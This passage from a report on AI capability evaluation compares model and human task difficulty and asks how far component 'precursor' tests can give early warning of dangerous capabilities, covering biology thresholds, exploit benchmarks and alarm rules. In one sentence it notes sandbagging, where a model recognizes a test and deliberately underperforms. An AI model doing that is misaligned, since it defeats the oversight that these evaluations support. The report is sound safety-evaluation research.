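| Exam | Correlation of model and student difficulty | All questions that about 90% of models solved | Hard questions that over 90% of models solved | Easy questions that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
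| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The disagreement is almost entirely in one direction. Nearly all the models solved many questions that students found hard, and most models rarely failed a question that students found easy. The low correlation for the medical exam is partly a ceiling effect, because when nearly every model solves three-quarters of the questions, those questions can barely be ranked by difficulty. On the other three exams, the models solved questions that were hard for students less consistently than questions in general, so human difficulty still had some influence.

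The last column may make the models look more reliable than they are. A question counts as failed only if more than half of the 21 models got it wrong, so an easy question that only GPT-5 got wrong would not appear there.

Models may encode human difficulty more accurately than their estimates suggest. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) studied 60 models using probes, which are simple formulas that predict a property of a question from the numbers inside a model as it processes the question. On questions held out from the probes' training, the best probes predicted human difficulty with a correlation of 0.88 for problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, and 0.81 for programming contests. On GSM8K, where the difficulty scores came from other models' results, the best correlation was 0.58.

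This suggests that models represent human difficulty more clearly than difficulty for models, which is one reason for caution about curricula built on model-measured difficulty. But GSM8K and the AMC also have different questions, so whether the difficulty scores came from people or models may not explain the whole gap. A probe also measures what a model represents rather than what it can do, so a model could represent a competition problem as hard and still solve it.

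### Word puzzles that people find easy

In a Dutch word puzzle, the strongest model tested solved most of the items that people missed, but still did best on the items that people found easy. van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, gave models and people three clues to a single word. For example, the clues might describe a football coach, an egg-based drink and a lawyer, and the answer is *advocaat*. Three people attempted each of the 200 test puzzles. The table gives the accuracy of some of the models, grouped by how many of the three people found the answer:

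| Model | None (43 puzzles) | One (47) | Two (53) | All three (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 13.1% | 14.8% | 24.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

Accuracy rises with human agreement across all four rows. For 11 of the 21 open models, accuracy dipped at some point as agreement rose, but every model did better on the puzzles that all three people solved than on those that nobody solved. If each person has a 30 per cent chance of solving a puzzle, all three will miss it about a third of the time, so the 72.5 per cent in the last row does not mean that the model solved puzzles beyond human ability.

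Models and people may find the same tasks hard even if they don't share prerequisites, because both have seen some words less often than others. The frequency of the answer in Dutch news correlated with success at 0.45 for models and 0.34 for people. Word frequency may also help to produce an order of learning.

An English word puzzle gave much more striking disagreements. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*. The solver gets seven letters and lists as many words as possible that use only those letters and include a particular one. The researchers had results from 10,000 people for each puzzle and tested 39 combinations of model and settings.

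The models usually missed some words that most people found. On average, 91 per cent of people found "data", but the models missed it 93.8 per cent of the time. They also missed "papa" 95.7 per cent of the time and "loll" 98.3 per cent, although more than 80 per cent of people found each word. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for models ranged from 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model.

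Weak models account for part of this result. Thirty of the 39 configurations were versions of Qwen3, and even the best of them found only 23 per cent of all the words. But the other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, missed these words too. "Data" appeared in five puzzles, which gives 195 attempts, and 93.8 per cent of them failed, leaving 12 successes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini made 45 of the attempts, so even if all 12 successes were theirs, they missed "data" 33 times.

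The contrast with people is probably somewhat exaggerated. People could use hints that listed how many words remained, with their first letters and lengths, but the models had no hints. Tuck and Verma also chose the most extreme words from a list of about 2,000. Missing "data" while finding a rarer word is also not an inversion in this report's sense, because neither word is a component of the other.

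### A high correlation with every pair reversed

A strong correlation between human and model difficulty can coexist with the wrong order for every pair that matters. Suppose there are ten tasks, numbered from easiest to hardest for people. They form five pairs in which the odd-numbered task is a component of the next one, so task 2 contains task 1, task 4 contains task 3, and so on. Now suppose that a model finds the composite easier in every pair:

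| | Easiest | | | | | | | | | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Model | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 9 |

Every task has moved by one place, so the squared differences add up to 10 and Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 60/990, or 0.94. Yet all five components are harder for the model than the composites that contain them. The correlation is high because it reflects the whole ranking, in which 40 of the 45 pairs of tasks are in the human order. Most of those 40 pairs compare tasks far apart, such as 2 and 9.

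Testing one finished model would reveal few of these inversions. If the model can do only the five tasks that are easiest for it, it passes tasks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the only visible inversion is that it passes task 6 but fails task 5. If it can do only the four or six easiest, no inversion is visible. Researchers therefore need to test models at several levels of ability and count inversions pair by pair, using the two-by-two table described earlier.

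### Other reasons for failing an easy task

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Zhou and colleagues found that the language models of the time made more mistakes on tasks that people found harder, but made some mistakes even on the easiest tasks. Newer models make mistakes on easy tasks less often. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, missed only 4.7 per cent of the Dutch puzzles that all three people solved. A model that fails an easy task may still have the skill it requires.

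One possible cause is tokenization. A model may receive "data" as a single token, without separate letters, which makes a spelling task harder for it than for a person. Tuck and Verma tested part of this explanation. Among the Qwen models, the number of tokens in a word did not help predict misses once they controlled for the number of letters. Splitting into more tokens therefore doesn't explain why the models did badly on long words. Tokenization could still make every word harder to spell, but this test would not detect that.

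The format of the test matters too. The Spelling Bee prompt asked for a list, and the best Qwen model gave about 13 valid words per puzzle out of an average of 47. A model that stops early can miss "data" even though it was never asked about that word. None of the models used a forbidden letter in its final answers, so they could apparently check letters and had more trouble thinking of words. In the Dutch puzzles, the order of the clues and the number of worked examples in the prompt made little difference, but turning off reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate from 4.7 to 12.6 per cent on the puzzles that everyone solved.

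Memorized answers can make a hard task look easy, which is the other half of an apparent inversion. A model may have seen a published exam question along with its answer. The Dutch clues came from Wikipedia, although the researchers rewrote them. When van Noord and Voors gave a simple keyword search the original Wikipedia descriptions and a list of 2,087 possible answers, it found the right answer 69 per cent of the time. A model that remembered those pages well could therefore solve many puzzles largely by matching words. Memory alone was not enough for the open models, all of which scored below 40 per cent. One way to check for memorized answers is to change the numbers in a question, as the MathCAMPS researchers did.

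Some apparent errors are mistakes in the marking. With the first answer key, 28 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in one run of the Dutch test counted as wrong. Of these, 3 fitted all the clues, and 7 were blank because the model had run out of tokens. van Noord and Voors added the valid alternatives to the key and marked every model again.

Careless errors on the easier test are harder to rule out, and they can produce many apparent inversions. A model might have success rates of 80 per cent on one skill, 70 per cent on another and 56 per cent on problems that need both. If its errors on separate tests are independent, it will fail a test of the first skill but pass a problem that needs both about 11 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.56). An agent can also fail by giving up. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and found that it had abandoned the task too early in 16.

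Repeating the easier test helps separate slips from missing skills. A model that slips 20 per cent of the time would fail six independent runs in a row about once in 16,000 attempts. In METR's data, every run of a given model on a given task had the same result in 83 per cent of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that the figure would be about 60 per cent if runs were independent and success depended only on the model and how long the task takes people. Many of the failures therefore do not look like random slips. But Zhao warns that runs launched together may fail together because of a fault in the computing system they share, so the repeats should come from separate batches.

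## What follows for tests meant to give early warning of dangerous capabilities

Evaluators want warning before a model gains a dangerous capability, so they often test for skills that should come earlier. They start with a threat model, an account of who might use the system to cause harm and how. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes using the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level at which developers need to add protections, and then designing tests to show when a system is approaching it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such thresholds among the features shared by the policies of 12 companies. The Frontier Model Forum's industry guidance, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), also covers leading indicators of emerging capabilities.

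Evaluators usually use precursor tasks to measure how close a model is to a dangerous capability. They break that capability into steps and test the easier ones. If the model passes, they test it more thoroughly or protect it more heavily. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing skills that are bottlenecks for an attacker, that cover the hardest part of the work, or that let the attacker operate on a much larger scale. In its example, the attackers are software developers inside a company. They can already program, so a test of basic programming would not show how much the model helps them.

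### Warnings and all-clears

Evaluators can treat a pass on a precursor task as a warning that the dangerous capability is nearer, and a failure as an all-clear until the next test. The all-clear depends on the precursor appearing before the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that many arguments for a system's safety assume this order.

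Failing a precursor test justifies an all-clear only if there is evidence that models that fail it almost never have the dangerous capability. Inversions, where a model has the dangerous capability but fails the precursor test, are direct evidence against this. Passing the test can still serve as a warning despite some inversions, if there is evidence that models that pass are closer to the dangerous capability than models that fail.

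A test can be good for ruling out a dangerous capability but useless as an early warning of it. A model that can't read can't follow written laboratory instructions, so failing a reading test would rule out that capability. But every current chatbot can read, so passing the test gives no warning.

An early-warning test best supports an all-clear when the dangerous task includes the easier task being tested. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) bases its proposal on this idea. It defines precursory capabilities as "but for" skills, without which a certain action is impossible, and would use them as earlier red lines. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes a plan for government AI safety institutes to alert each other when a model reaches one.

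It is hard to know which skills a model must learn before it can acquire a dangerous capability. One of the small addition networks learned to write the tens digit without ever learning to write the units digit. An evaluator who assumed the school order, units before tens, would have seen it fail on units and wrongly concluded that it could not write the tens digit. Rankings of human difficulty don't solve this problem, because they can agree with a model's overall ranking and still put the most important pairs of skills in the wrong order.

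Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways a warning can fail. The time between a model gaining the precursor skill and gaining the dangerous one may be shorter than the time between tests, or a single cause may produce both skills at once. For example, a better way of prompting models could improve both on the same day.

### Component tests in current use

Anthropic uses component tests for biology. Its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes a test in which the model receives RNA sequences with measured scores but isn't told what the scores mean. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design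 new ones that score highly. Anthropic calls this a "necessary but insufficient" early indicator of the ability to design new biological sequences.

If CB-2 requires the skill, failing the test is evidence that a model has not reached CB-2. But Opus 5 did better on average than three-quarters of the 57 human specialists who had taken the test, so the test no longer provides that evidence. The pass does not show that the model has reached CB-2 either, because the skill alone is not enough. Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged this problem, which it called the "zone of ambiguity", in February when it announced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high.

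Opus 5 scored about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on automated tests of component biology skills, but an early version of it did worse on a larger project. Anthropic had the models run a protein-design campaign from start to finish, with a budget of $10,000 and 24 hours. They had to design 30 proteins that would bind to a muscle-regulating protein but not to a closely related one. Mythos 5 ran the campaign once and delivered all 30. The early version of Opus 5 tried twice and delivered 17 unranked designs the first time and none the second, largely because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to measure the difference, but they show how a model can have the component skills and still fail to combine them.

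Anthropic's tests of AI research skills have gone through the same change. Anthropic used to treat a set of research tasks as "rule-out" tests, meaning that a model that failed them probably lacked the skills needed to speed up AI research much. Opus 5 beat the best human results on all but two of the tasks, and Anthropic no longer relies on the set. It now relies mainly on its staff's experience working with the model and on measures of how fast the company's research is progressing.

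Cybersecurity has the clearest example of a hierarchy. ExploitBench divides the work of exploiting a software flaw into 16 measurable achievements, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the program. Anthropic ran four models on 41 flaws, prompting them to continue if they stopped early:

| Model | Average achievements per attempt, out of 16 | Complete exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.18 | 0 |
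| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.14 | 99 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 132 |

In a further set of attempts without the extra prompting, the average number of achievements less than doubled between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, while the number of complete exploits rose about fiftyfold. Opus 4.8's partial successes gave a warning that an evaluator would have missed by counting only complete exploits, since there were almost none. However, the partial successes gave little indication of how large the next increase would be. The increase did not surprise Anthropic because it already had Mythos 5, but it could have surprised a developer without a stronger model for comparison.

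### Whether the tests would catch a sudden change

Anthropic's more recent decisions on CB-2 depend on what its models still do badly. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 placed the model below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. This reasoning is sound only if a model needs the missing skills to replace an expert. A human expert certainly needs good judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, but a model might partly compensate for poor judgement by trying many more ideas.

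The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz raised a related doubt in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), after Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 as well. He agreed with the decision and thought it unlikely that such a modest improvement had crossed the threshold. But he expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, producing a step change, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". He also asked what result would have triggered the threshold.

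The results he quotes from Anthropic show why this is hard to answer. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their plans without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5 two months earlier. Yet no plan had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If feasibility is the last missing component, the days saved are a poor guide to when plans will become feasible.

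Anthropic's closest answers came before Mowshowitz's post. In February, it conceded that the science of evaluation was too undeveloped to settle whether a model had passed a threshold, and said it added the relevant protections when it was unsure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its misalignment assessment that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale", but doesn't list this as a limitation of its biology tests specifically. Adding protections early reduces the harm if a test fails to give warning, but doesn't make the test more likely to give it.

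*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, agreed that the model was probably below CB-2. It objected that the decision relied heavily on perhaps fewer than ten human experts, and that Anthropic had not reported any independent check. It also estimated that human participants in the RNA test had two to ten times the model's resources. If so, the model's score may understate its ability, which matters most when evaluators treat a low score as evidence that a model is not dangerous.

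*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay from June 2026, argues that the thresholds are biased because showing that a model has crossed CB-2 requires evidence about the whole process, whereas one missing step is enough to argue that it has not. It proposes keeping the thresholds and adding warning levels below them, based on things developers can measure, such as how long a task takes or how much a person has to correct. Developers would commit in advance to which results trigger more protection. Because the proposal uses component tests to give warnings rather than to rule out danger, it could still work despite some inversions in the prerequisite order.

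### How many components an alarm should require

An evaluator with several component tests also has to decide how many a model must pass to trigger the alarm. Suppose a dangerous capability has five components, and a model that has just acquired it still fails each component test 8 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the model has a 0.92⁵, or 66 per cent, chance of passing all five. An alarm that requires all five passes will therefore be late 34 per cent of the time.

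An alarm that requires only one pass will be late only if the model fails all five tests, and the chance of that is 0.08⁵, or about 3 in a million. But it will also go off for many harmless models. Suppose that a model far from the dangerous capability passes each test 30 per cent of the time. The results for each rule are then:

| Passes needed | Alarm is late | Alarm goes off for a harmless model |
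|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.0003% | 83% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.02% | 47% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.5% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 5% | 3% |
| 5 of 5 | 34% | 0.2% |

Requiring three or four passes looks like a sensible compromise, but these figures are invented, and the 8 per cent may be optimistic. Liu and colleagues found 22 inversions in 76 cases, which implies a rate of about 16 per cent per comparison if each composite had two components. At that rate, an alarm requiring all five passes would be late about 59 per cent of the time. Some of those inversions probably came from confusing tests, but tests of dangerous capabilities can be confusing too.

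The assumption of independence is more misleading. A model may fail all five tests for the same reason, such as a fault in the testing software or a habit of refusing anything that looks dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart also warn of sandbagging, where a model recognizes a test and deliberately does badly. If the five failures always happened together, every rule in the table would be late 8 per cent of the time. The strictest rule would then be late less often than the table shows, but the rule requiring one pass would be late about 24,000 times as often.

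Even an occasional shared failure removes most of the protection that extra tests seem to give. Suppose a model refuses all five tests 2 per cent of the time and otherwise fails them independently, with each test's overall failure rate still at 8 per cent. The alarm that needs only one pass is then late 2 per cent of the time, and a hundred more tests of the same kind would not help. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using different formats and by testing versions of the model without trained refusals, as Anthropic does for biology.

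### Checking precursors during training

Evaluators can measure these rates on training runs instead of guessing them from a syllabus. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. If a story mentions "Mira Voss" once, a model with this ability will predict "Voss" the next time it reads "Mira". In small transformers, one attention head first has to record which token came before each position. A second head in a later layer uses that record to find the earlier "Mira" and copy what followed. The first head is a structural prerequisite, and a one-layer network can't learn induction this way.

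Howe trained 30 two-layer networks that could learn induction and 15 networks that could not, because their training text had no repetition or they had only one layer. An alarm went off when the first head reached a set strength. It went off before induction emerged in all 30 networks, by a median of 975 training steps, about 15 per cent of the time induction took to emerge. It did not go off in any of the other 15. An evaluator who tested less often than every 975 steps could still have missed the interval between the alarm and induction in many of the runs.

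The alarm worked because it measured the network's internal mechanism. A rule based on the training loss was equally good at predicting which networks would learn first, but it typically gave only 50 steps' notice. Small early improvements in the networks' ability to copy patterns did not predict the timing (correlation −0.03). This is a problem for precursor tasks, which measure a model's abilities rather than its internal mechanism.

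Howe then designed an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful even without induction. All ten networks that could not learn induction now developed the first head and set off the alarm. Howe could not have discovered this problem without including those networks. A structural prerequisite can therefore give false warnings, even though its absence still indicates that the capability has not developed. When the alarm also required some early success at copying, it did not go off in any of those ten networks. In the ten that learned induction, it still went off before induction developed, by a median of 1,900 steps.

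The prerequisite also came first in checkpoints from three families of public models. An OLMo 2 checkpoint at a billion tokens had the first head but not induction. But the studies of learning order, from Howe's to that of Liu and colleagues, all concern small models and harmless tasks. They show how to check a precursor but don't validate one for a dangerous capability in a leading model.

Developers can run that check. Anthropic already tests several snapshots of a model during training, but for each automated biology test it reports only the highest score. That score is a reasonable estimate of the most a model can do, but it doesn't show the order in which the skills appeared. With scores for every snapshot, on both the components and a harmless composite task, researchers could count inversions directly.

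### Skills added after the test

A test result that finds no dangerous capability can also become outdated without any change to the model's parameters. Scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work, can supply a missing component. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5 per cent of the flaws of one type in a security test. With new scaffolding, it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Further training can have a similar effect, and a model may pick up a missing skill from examples in its prompt.

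People can also supply components that a model lacks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy research centre CSIS, compares an attacker's progress to a ladder on which the attacker already has some rungs and AI adds others. A model that fails a laboratory-skills test may still be dangerous if it can provide design skills to a trained biologist who lacks only those. CSIS therefore recommends measuring how much the model changes a credible route to harm, not just whether it passes each task. To rule out the danger, evaluators would have to show that neither the model nor its likely users and tools could supply the missing step.

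Testing the target capability directly avoids any assumption about the order in which its components develop. Evaluators can do this for many cybersecurity tasks in an isolated system. They can't ethically ask a model to develop a real weapon, but they can give it a harmless project of similar length and structure, as Anthropic did with the muscle protein. Such projects take longer and cost more than component tests, so evaluators can run fewer of them. Component tests remain useful for deciding when to run a full project.

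Failing a direct test still does not prove that a model lacks the capability, because it might have succeeded with better scaffolding. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and so the latest point at which developers must act. They also conclude that developers should not rely mainly on evaluations to ensure safety.
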